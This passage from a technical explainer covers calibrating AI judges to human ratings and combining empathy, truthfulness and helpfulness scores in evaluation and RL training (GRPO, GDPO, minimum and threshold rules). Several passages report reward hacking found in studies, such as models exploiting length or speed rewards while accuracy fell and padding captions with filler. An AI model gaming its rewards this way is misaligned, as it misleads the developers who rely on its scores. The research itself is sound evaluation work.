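| No calibration | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Matching mean and spread | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Straight line by optimal transport | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

With optimal transport, 32 chosen anchors worked as well as 128 random ones. Choosing the anchors requires human scores for a large pool of conversations, so it saves work only afterwards, when each new judge has to score just 32 conversations. Züfle and colleagues recommend 32 anchors and, for simplicity, matching mean and spread. They also tried matching only the lowest and highest scores, which was worse than no calibration because two extreme conversations determined the whole mapping.

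When the same maps were then applied to 200 phone-style conversations about flight bookings, most of them between a person and an AI agent, the average distance between the judges' distributions for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.19. But the judges were still poor at telling which of two conversations had gone better. People agreed with one another on 84% of pairs about whether the agent had completed the task. Picking the shorter conversation was right for 65% of pairs, and no judge did better than 65%. Scores from different judges can therefore look comparable even when all the judges are bad at judging.

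### A Rasch model anchored to human ratings

The Rasch model separates answer quality, judge severity and value difficulty, and can calibrate several judges at once. Human ratings of the anchor answers fix the quality of those answers and the difficulty of each value. Each judge's severity and thresholds are then estimated from its scores on the anchors. A new answer's mapped score is the quality that best explains the scores it received, given the judges' estimated severity and thresholds.

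Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 social media comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, as anchors to place 33 language models on the human scale. The method's main practical advantage is that the judges don't all have to score the same new answers. If one provider's service is down for a day, the other judges' scores are still on the same scale.

The method also has more built-in checks than the simpler maps. For example, it can detect thresholds in the wrong order or a judge whose severity changes from one question to the next. But it can't correct a difference in spread between judges. If an answer gets only one score from one judge, the method converts each score to a fixed new score, as the simpler maps do, so answers tied at 5 stay tied. Sachdeva and Boudol used the model to diagnose differences between raters. They did not test whether mapped scores for new comments came closer to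 human ratings, so the model's accuracy as a calibration method is less well established than that of quantile matching.

### Correcting an average instead of single scores

A developer who only needs to know how empathetic the assistant's replies are on average doesn't have to convert any single score. Prediction-powered estimation combines a small sample that people have scored with a much larger one that only the judge has scored:

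corrected average = w × (judge's average on the large sample) + average of (human score − w × judge's score) on the small sample

The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose the judge's average is 4.70 on 10,000 replies. On 100 randomly chosen replies, the judge averages 4.75 and people average 4.10. The corrected average is 4.70 + (4.10 − 4.75), or 4.05, with a weight of 1, and the human average of 4.10 with a weight of 0.

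This method doesn't assume anything about the shape of the judge's errors, or even that the judge ranks replies well, but the replies that people score must be a random sample of those being evaluated. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The method can't show which replies are cold, so it doesn't help with choosing between two replies or with training. To compare two versions of an assistant, the developer needs a human-scored sample from each, because the judge may be more lenient with one of them.

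*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) extended the method to product search at Amazon, estimating the average share of the top four results that were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches alone, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding 3,000 searches labelled by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.67, roughly what 44 human-labelled searches would have achieved. These figures come from only 50 random draws, so the size of the gain is uncertain. With 60,000 machine-labelled searches there was no gain. Even so, with 100 human-labelled searches, the method identified the best of three versions of a search system, and a later trial with real customers confirmed the choice.

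### What calibration changed in essay marking

The essay study *LLM Judges as Raters* shows how much calibration helps when a score decides whether somebody passes. Veerendra Sunkavalli calibrated each judge on a random sample of the Brazilian essays and tested it on 400 others, repeating this 200 times. This part of the study was not planned in advance. The table gives the typical error across the judges (root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily) with 100 anchors. It also shows the pass-or-fail errors of Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, at a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000:

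| Calibration | Typical error (points) | Essays wrongly failed | Essays wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Constant offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Straight line | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Quantile matching | 178 | 14% | 14% |

A constant offset removed most of the error that any of these methods could correct. It needed few anchor essays, since the error was 167 points with 10 and 162 with 30. For Nova Lite, the offset cut the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got 26% of the essays wrong. The remaining errors come from disagreements about particular essays, which no shift or stretch of the scale can fix. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

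The poor result of quantile matching can be explained more simply by the judges' weak correlation with the human marks than by overfitting, which is Sunkavalli's explanation. The correlation was about 0.52, and the human marks had an SD of about 180 points. At that correlation, any map that gives the judge's marks the full human spread has a typical error of about 177 points, however many anchors it uses, while the best regression line has an error of about 154. Sunkavalli found almost exactly these errors. Quantile matching reproduced the human distribution as intended, but this made the errors on single essays larger.

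The best method depends on how the scores will be used. Regression or isotonic regression suits decisions about single replies, and quantile matching suits reports on how many replies fall into each score band. Prediction-powered estimation is the safest choice for estimating a system's average score on one value, such as empathy.

### How many anchors are enough?

The tests suggest using roughly 30 to 200 anchors for each judge and value. The essay results hardly improved after 30, and Züfle and colleagues settled on 32. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping at 200 left the error 5% to 6% above the lowest reached, and stopping at 100 left it about 9% above. Stopping at a fixed number worked better than five automatic rules for detecting when the map had stopped improving.

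More flexible maps need more anchors. Morandi compared a regression line with a small neural network that can learn almost any smooth curve. With 100 anchors, both reduced the average error from 0.71 points to below 0.08. With 1,500 anchors, the line's error on single answers was still 0.36 points, while the network's had fallen from 0.34 to 0.32. Even this small gain may overstate the network's advantage, because Morandi created the judge's scores artificially, with a bend that no straight line could fit. Morandi also used GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones.

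Extra anchors also can't help when a task mixes too many scoring criteria. In one of the datasets Subasic and colleagues used, every question had its own rubric, and no method calibrated the judges well. Empathy, truthfulness and helpfulness also have different criteria, so a developer should fit a separate map for each.

Morandi suggests watching the slope of the regression line and investigating the judge if the slope may be below 0.3, because the judge's scores then carry little information about the human scores. This check can miss a weak judge whose scores have a narrow spread. In the worked example, the human scores were spread 2.25 times as widely as the judge's, so a correlation of only 0.2 would still produce a slope of 0.45. Checking the correlation directly is safer.

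### A procedure for three judges and three values

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* used a method the phone company could follow. Three judges scored four qualities, and the researchers used 330 ratings by panels of specialists to fit a separate isotonic map for each judge on each quality. A second panel rescored 30 of the cases, which showed how closely people agreed.

The phone company could do the same in these steps:

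1. Draw 150 replies at random from real conversations. If clearly bad replies are rare, add some and give them less weight in the fitting, so that they count only as much as they do in normal use.
2. Have two people score every reply for empathy, truthfulness and helpfulness, one value at a time. The people scoring truthfulness need the company's policies.
3. Have all three judges score all three values on these replies, with a fresh call for each value. This takes 1,350 judge scores, or three times as many as if each judge scored only its own value.
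4. Fit one map for each judge and value on 100 of the replies, starting with a constant offset. Use a more flexible map only if it does better on the other 50.
5. Go back to one judge per value for everyday scoring, and convert each score with the map for that judge and value.

Only three of the nine maps are in daily use. The other six make up the overlap, which separates a judge's severity from the difficulty of a value. If the empathy and helpfulness judges also give the anchor replies low truthfulness scores, the low scores are less likely to be a quirk of the truthfulness judge. The extra maps also provide a replacement if a provider withdraws a judge. But Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) point out in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* that a larger panel uses up more of the limited human labels for fitting and checking.

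The full overlap works only with prompted language models. The phone company's truthfulness classifier and helpfulness reward model can't score empathy. For these two judges, the company has to rely on the human anchors, perhaps with a prompted model as a second opinion on each value. Isotonic regression can turn the classifier's underlying score into the chance that a human checker would call the reply true.

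The reward model is harder to calibrate because it was trained only on comparisons between answers to the same message. A reward of 2.3 may therefore mean something different for a question about fees than for one about a lost phone. The company should check whether one map fits both kinds of question before using it for all replies.

Any change to the rubric also requires new maps, because it can change how severe each judge is. When Sunkavalli's judges gave the same Brazilian essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 SDs of the human marks, depending on the judge.

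### Checking for changes in a judge

Developers can also use the anchor set to check whether an update has changed a judge. They have the old and new versions score the same anchors, then test whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. This test requires no new human scores, and if the judge has changed, developers can reuse the old ones to fit a new map.

In the essay study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. Checking for a change in agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, was less efficient. With 20 essays, this check detected the 133-point drop between two versions of Claude Sonnet only 77% of the time.

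Fitting a new offset on 100 essays removed this drop on average, but the correction for any one update could still be off by up to about 13 points. The phone company therefore shouldn't treat a change in the empathy score of one or two hundredths of the scale after an update as meaningful.

Providers don't always announce updates, so the company should use dated model versions where they exist and rerun a few anchors on a schedule. Sunkavalli had every judge mark 12 fixed essays at intervals, with randomness turned off, and these checks revealed that Claude Sonnet 4 had been withdrawn.

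These checks detect changes in the judge but not in the replies. If the assistant starts writing in a new style, the old anchors no longer represent the replies being scored, and the map may be wrong even though the judge is the same. Each new version of the assistant therefore requires human scores for some of its replies.

### Whose ratings should set the scale?

Calibration makes a judge's scores resemble those of one group of people, and the choice of group can change a decision. In the worked example, a reply that the judge scored 4.9 became 4.45 on a scale set by people whose ratings had a mean of 4.0 and an SD of 0.9. Suppose those people were communication experts, and customers rated the same anchor replies more generously, with a mean of 4.4 and an SD of 0.6. The reply would get 4.70 on the customers' scale, so with a pass mark of 4.5 it would pass only on that scale.

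If the groups differ only in strictness, the company can convert one group's scores to the other's scale. This doesn't work if the groups rank the replies differently, as the experts and support-seekers may have done in the study by Kumar and colleagues. Averaging the two groups' ratings would then produce a scale that matches neither group's judgement.

The best group of human raters to use as a standard depends on what the score is for. The customer is the authority on whether a reply made her feel understood, and Züfle and colleagues also used the participants' own ratings as their standard. Trained raters are better for spotting faults that ordinary readers often miss, such as endorsing an accusation that nobody has checked. Crowdworkers are cheaper, but their ratings are the hardest to justify as a standard for empathy because they are neither experts nor the people the replies were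 written for.

Staff who know the company's policy, rather than customers, should set the scale for truthfulness. Most customers don't know that closing an account takes ten days, so a judge calibrated to their ratings would learn to accept a reply that promises two. For helpfulness, customers can say whether the reply answered their question, but the company should also check whether they managed to close the account.

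The three scales may therefore come from three different groups, which makes it even less safe to assume that a 4 means the same on each. The company should name the group with each score, for example "4.45 for empathy, on the scale of trained raters". Where experts and customers disagree about empathy, it can fit a separate map to each group's ratings and report both scores.

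## How should the scores for different values be combined?

After calibration, the phone company may know that customers would give a reply 4 for empathy and that its own staff would give it 4 for truthfulness, but not whether the two 4s are worth the same. An equally weighted average assumes they are, so a rise in empathy from 3 to 4 fully offsets a fall in truthfulness from 4 to 3, however much a false statement harms the customer.

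The exchange rate between two values is how many points of one make up for losing one point of the other. It depends on what the company cares about, so scoring more replies won't reveal it. The company could estimate a rate from customers' choices between whole replies, but it would then be adopting the customers' priorities.

### What Sen's result rules out

Economists have a similar problem when they combine the welfare of different people. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, concerns procedures that turn individual rankings of several options into one overall ranking. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives four conditions for such a procedure:

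- It works for any coherent set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the overall ranking puts X above Y.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two (independence).
- No individual is a dictator, whose strict preferences always decide the overall ranking.

Except in the very simplest cases, no procedure meets all four.

Scores contain more information than rankings, but the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still applies if nobody can compare one person's scores with another's. Suppose each person's scores are on an interval scale with its own arbitrary zero and unit. If Ann scores X at 4 and Y at 3, a different zero and unit would turn these scores into 100 and 0 without changing what they mean. The size of the gap between two options is therefore meaningless by itself, and only their order counts. The independence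 condition rules out comparing that gap with gaps involving other options, so the procedure can use only rankings.

*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) replaces persons with the dimensions of a concept. In the phone company's case, the values take the place of persons, and the candidate replies are the options. The mathematics stays the same, but a dictator is now a value, such as truthfulness, whose ranking always prevails.

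Combining scores for different values is harder in one respect than combining different people's welfare. Economists can usually assume the same type of scale for everyone, but separate judges may return yes-or-no verdicts, ordinal ratings and interval rewards. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya which shows that no procedure can meet a set of plausible conditions when scale types are mixed. Reducing every score to a ranking discards information, and turning rankings into numbers is arbitrary.

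Even so, Sen's result is less of an obstacle for values than for persons. A dictator wrongs the other citizens, but a company may reasonably decide that truthfulness always comes first. The company can also decide how many points of empathy a point of truthfulness is worth, whereas Arrow thought that comparisons between persons had no meaning. Hedden and Nebel argue that overall comparisons remain possible because the impossibility theorem assumes that measurement restricts aggregation more than it does. Prices show why this is plausible. When a shop switches from kilos to pounds, its price per unit changes but the customer's bill stays the same. Likewise, if a judge's scores all doubled, the company could halve that judge's weight and get the same ranking.

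So Sen's result allows a weighted sum of empathy and truthfulness, but someone has to choose the weights, because the judges' scores don't determine them. The same is true when a company combines several values across several groups of customers. According to *Multidimensional welfare aggregation*, attractive procedures then depend on comparisons between dimensions as well as between individuals.

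### Hidden weights

Equal weights in a formula rarely give judges equal influence. Suppose three independent judges score the same replies, with standard deviations (SDs) of 0.3 for empathy, 0.5 for truthfulness and 4 for helpfulness. The variance of the sum is:

0.3² + 0.5² + 4² = 0.09 + 0.25 + 16 = 16.34

Helpfulness contributes 97.9% of this variance, truthfulness 1.5% and empathy 0.6%, so the total measures almost nothing but helpfulness. The average published by Kashyap and colleagues has the same problem to a lesser degree.

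According to *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adding raw scores amounts to weighting each judge's standardised score by that judge's standard deviation (SD). This is because any raw score equals the judge's mean plus its SD times the standardised score, and the means don't affect which reply scores higher. To give the three judges equal influence, the company would have to divide each judge's scores by that judge's SD.

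The right standard deviation depends on how the company uses the scores. In training, only differences between replies to the same message matter. A reward model's scores may vary widely from one message to another but hardly at all between replies to one message. Weights based on the overall standard deviation would then give that model too little influence.

### Normalising the total or each score

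Many developers train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works like this when there are several judges:

1. The model writes a group of replies to one message.
2. Each judge scores every reply, and the developer's software adds up the scores.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean total from each reply's total and divides by the SD of the totals. The result is the reply's advantage.
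4. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

The third step puts the total on a standard scale, but only after the judge with the widest spread has dominated it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, reverse the order. They standardise each judge's scores within the group first and then add them:

advantage = sum over judges of weight × (score − judge's group mean) / judge's group SD

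They then standardise the advantages across the whole training batch, so that adding more judges doesn't make the updates larger.

Their small example has two replies and two yes-or-no rewards, so each reply's total is 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the advantages before the final batch step:

| Totals of the two replies | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
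| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

Under GRPO, a reply that beats the other on both rewards gets no more credit than one that beats it on a single reward, whereas GDPO gives it twice as much. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This distinguishes the two cases too, but the resulting model never produced the required format in a test of calling software tools.

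GDPO did better than GRPO in most of the paper's tests. In tool calling, a small Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its format was correct 80.7% and 76.3% of the time. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a small DeepSeek model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it broke a length limit less often with GDPO. However, it had scored 29.8% before training with either method, so on this test GDPO mainly avoided a loss of accuracy. For the two larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate in four of the ten comparisons and tied in one. In coding with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and overlong answers.

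All these rewards came from fixed rules, such as matching a correct answer or running a program. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, is closer to using one judge per value, because AI judges scored image captions for correctness, completeness and language. When the three scores were added before normalising, training made a small Qwen model worse on all three benchmarks. On one that measures correctness and completeness, its score fell from 43.3 to 38.0, whereas normalising each score separately raised it to 52.0. This comparison used only one base model, but the difference is large.

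GDPO still sets an exchange rate between values. With equal weights, one standard deviation (SD) of empathy is worth one SD of truthfulness, and both SDs depend on which replies are in the group. Suppose reply A scores 5 for empathy and 3 for truthfulness, and reply B scores 4 on both. Their raw totals tie at 8. If a third reply scores 4.5 for empathy and 1 for truthfulness, the truthfulness scores are more widely spread, so a point of truthfulness counts for less than a point of empathy and A comes out ahead. If the third reply scores 1 for empathy and 3.5 for truthfulness instead, B comes out ahead. GDPO can combine scales that nobody has made comparable because it lets the order of A and B depend on another reply, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

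### When equal spread amplifies noise

Standardising every judge's scores to the same spread also gives a poor judge more influence. If the empathy judge's scores, with an SD of 0.3, were just random noise, they would make up 0.6% of the variance of the raw sum but a third of the variance of the standardised sum.

When a judge gives nearly every reply the same score, dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny difference into a large advantage. Suppose a safety judge gives seven replies a 5 and one reply a 4. The reply with a 4 gets an advantage of −2.47, and the other seven get +0.35. A reward model that gives seven replies 2.31 and one reply 2.30 produces the same advantages, although a gap of 0.01 may mean nothing. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's updates that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. If the variance falls to a hundredth and the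 noise stays the same, the bound rises a hundredfold. The derivation is for a single reward, but GDPO does the same division for every judge.

Some versions of GDPO add a small constant to each SD. According to *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), this stabilises rewards that barely vary, such as a format check that every answer passes. But the constant has little effect on SDs much larger than it, so it wouldn't help with the safety judge. GRPO can amplify noise too. If the kinder replies are less truthful, the total scores may be almost equal, and dividing by their tiny SD inflates the remaining differences.

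Another approach uses only the order of the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that replaces the scores in a group with ranks. The argument is that reward models learn from comparisons, so only the order of their outputs can be trusted. This is slightly overstated, because the gap between two Bradley-Terry rewards represents the predicted odds that one reply is preferred to the other. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, since neighbouring replies end up one full rank apart even if their scores differ by 0.01.

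Bai and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, propose a compromise between ranks and raw scores. For each judge and group of replies, their method works as follows:

1. Sort the replies by score and measure the gaps between neighbours.
2. Divide each gap by a multiple of the judge's interquartile range (the width of the middle half of its scores across the batch), add 1 and take the logarithm. This shrinks large gaps more than small ones.
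3. Divide by the sum of the shrunken gaps, and use the results to place the replies between 0 and 1.
4. Convert these positions to values on a normal curve.

Suppose four replies score 1, 2, 3 and 30, and the divisor is 1. The gap between 3 and 30 makes up 93% of the range before the logarithm and 71% after it, so one extreme score affects the update less.

The method handles outliers better than it handles a judge whose scores barely vary. Because the third step always makes the gaps add up to 1, a group whose only gap is 0.01 ends up with the same spread as a group whose only gap is 2. If a judge gave 5 to almost every reply, the interquartile range would be zero, and the published formula would divide by zero. Dividing each judge's scores by a fixed standard deviation, measured once over many messages, is simpler and keeps small differences within a group small.

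Bai and colleagues also correct for judges whose scores rise and fall together, so that a good overall impression that raises both scores isn't counted twice. If the empathy and helpfulness scores correlate at 0.7 and truthfulness correlates with neither, the correction gives each of the first two about 77% of the weight of truthfulness. With only two judges whose scores have equal spread, the correction only rescales the total, so it can't change which reply wins. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which adds a related correction to GDPO, notes that its correction can also reduce to a common change of scale.

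In a test on a small model, the full method scored 83.6 on following instructions, compared with 78.6 for GDPO and 76.5 for GRPO. But it scored 21.5 on creative writing, below GDPO (24.0), GRPO (26.1) and the model before this training (30.1). On a much larger model, the full method scored 89.0% on creative writing, compared with 82.5% for GRPO, but Bai and colleagues don't report a GDPO run at that size. The evidence that quantiles improve on GDPO therefore comes from one small model with mixed results.

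### Four rules, four winners

A weighted sum is only one way to combine scores. Suppose the phone company's model has written four replies to the bereaved customer, and the company has put all the scores on a 0-to-1 scale:

| Reply | Empathy | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: kind and clear, but promises closure in two days | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 | **2.15** | 0.26 | 0.30 |
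| B: correct instructions in a cool tone | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.10 | **0.28** | 0.40 |
| C: brief condolence and the correct fee and waiting time, but no instructions | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.25 | **0.50** |
| D: warm sympathy and no information | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The false promise has the highest sum, B has the highest product and C has the highest minimum. A fourth rule is to pick the most empathetic reply among those that score at least 0.8 for truthfulness, which gives D.

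The rules for combining scores require different kinds of comparison between values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparing levels (whether one person is better off than another) from comparing units (whether one gain is larger than another). A sum requires only comparable units, while a minimum requires comparable levels. A product requires a meaningful zero for each value but no common unit, since doubling one judge's scores doubles every reply's product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

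If the scores are combined in a weighted sum, an error in how widely one judge's scores are spread does the most harm, while adding a constant to all of a judge's scores does none. In training, the model can make up for a low truthfulness score with a high empathy score, and it will tend to raise whichever score is easiest to raise. In the mathematics experiments by Liu and colleagues, models earned almost the full reward for short answers within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 made little difference to how often answers were too long. The model may therefore learn priorities that differ from the weights the developer chose.

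**Taking the minimum** is the rule most sensitive to offsets between judges, because the strictest judge usually gives the lowest score. If the empathy judge scored every reply 0.25 too low, C's minimum would fall to 0.25 and the reply with the false promise would win with 0.30. The ranking by sum would not change. Training on the minimum would concentrate on the strictest judge's score, because improving any other score would not raise the minimum.

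Tu and colleagues connect several rules through the power mean, here for two scores a and b:

power mean = ((aᵖ + bᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p is the ordinary average when p = 1. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks replies in the same order as the product of their scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. Shi and colleagues used the harmonic mean, where p = −1, as the empathy reward in their experiment.

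Tu and colleagues chose training pairs for an emotional support assistant using the lower of each answer's two scores, one for practical help and one for emotional quality. On 406 turns from conversations kept out of training, the lower score averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for a model trained to imitate human supporters. Practical help averaged 0.72, compared with 0.53, and emotional quality 0.71, compared with 0.47. In simulated conversations, the new model led the original, untuned model by 0.33 on the first turn, but the lead had disappeared by the fifth.

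The same Llama judge selected the training pairs and scored the results, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. The main comparisons are with the untuned and imitation-trained models, not with a model trained the same way using the sum of the scores. They show that the whole procedure worked, but not how much of the gain came from using the minimum score.

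**Multiplying the scores** makes small errors most harmful when a score is near zero. If the truthfulness judge gave the false promise 0.35 instead of 0.30, its product would rise to 0.30 and it would beat B. A model in training gains as much from raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 as from raising it from 0.5 to 1, so training would favor easy ways to raise its worst score slightly. The rule also fails with unbounded rewards, because two negative rewards multiply to a positive number. Tu and colleagues include the geometric mean in their family of rules but trained only with the minimum, so their results don't show how well a product works.

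**A truthfulness threshold, then empathy.** The worst error under this rule is to let a false reply pass the threshold, because its rank then depends only on its empathy score. The spread of the empathy scores doesn't matter when the company only picks the top reply, since empathy is never weighed against truthfulness. Training would favour replies such as D, which say nothing that could be false.

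Ye and colleagues saw similar behaviour in image captions. When they set only an upper limit on length, captions became 39% shorter than before training and the correctness and completeness score fell, possibly because the model was avoiding mistakes by saying less. In another run, they stopped requiring that a correct claim refer to something a person could point to in the image, and the model filled its captions with fluent remarks about calm and tranquillity. The phone company's assistant could similarly pad its answers with phrases like "We know how hard this must be".

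A threshold can work well when the first judge is reliable. Liu and colleagues gave the reward for a short answer only if the answer was also correct. With GDPO, this condition raised a DeepSeek model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, the score rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were too long. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect with the condition than without it. However, these problems had known answers, and a truthfulness judge without the company's policies would make far more mistakes.

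The rule also helps when every reply in a group is false. If the scores were summed, the kindest false reply would get the highest advantage. With a threshold, all the false replies get a reward of zero, so none of them gains an advantage. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when rewarding both accuracy and speed. If all the answers to a question were wrong, only speed separated them, and models learned to exploit this. The paper's solution was to drop questions to which the model had given no correct answer.

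Bai and colleagues use a less strict version. If a reply scores below 0.5 on its main requirements, they cap its reward-model score at its score on those requirements. The phone company could add a second threshold for helpfulness, which would rule out D.

### Balancing the updates instead of the scores

Gradient-based balancing avoids adding scores at all. A gradient shows how to change a model's parameters to reduce its error on one value. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained models on separate sets of preferred and rejected answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. At each step, their method looks for a combined change that improves all four. It finds the weights, which add up to 1, that minimise the length of this vector:

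sum over values of weight × gradient / loss

The loss measures how far the model still is from matching the preferences. The method gives more weight to a value whose gradient is small relative to its loss, on the assumption that the model needs the most improvement on that value.

The benefits were small. For the Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters, the overall margin of wins over losses rose by 2.3 percentage points from 13.8, the only statistically significant overall gain among the five methods. Compared with equal weights, the gain on each separate value was 0.3 to 0.7 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues note that their four sets of preferences overlap heavily, so the values may have conflicted too little for the method to help much.

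The method uses only which answer each judge prefers, so it does no harm if one judge gives consistently higher scores than another or spreads its scores more widely. Wrong preferences can still harm training. If a judge preferred answers at random, its loss would stay high while its gradients largely cancelled out. The method could then give that judge more weight, as it would for a neglected value, and the model would be trained more on noise. If a judge consistently preferred longer answers, the model would learn to write them, as it would under the other rules.

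The method also depends on comparable losses. Vári-Kakas and colleagues credit much of its success to using the same loss formula for every value, an advantage a developer would lose by mixing a classifier's loss with a reward model's. The method still requires a choice between values. Training stops at a compromise once no change can improve every value at once, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm determines which compromise that is.

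### Reporting a profile without a total

The phone company can also report the three scores side by side and leave out the total. An error by one judge then affects only that judge's score. The most harmful error is an offset, where a judge scores every reply too high or too low by the same amount, because readers may still compare the three scores with each other. Separate scores alone can't be used for ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs one number per reply. But developers can still exploit them when choosing between versions, by advertising whichever score improved.

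None of the four replies scores at least as high as another on every value, so their profiles don't show which is best. The company would have to decide what it is willing to give up, or write a better reply. If it corrected the waiting time in A, the scores might be 0.85 for empathy, 1.00 for truthfulness and 0.85 for helpfulness. The sum, the product and the minimum would all rank this reply above the other four. Only the rule with a single truthfulness threshold would still rank D first, because D scores slightly higher for empathy.
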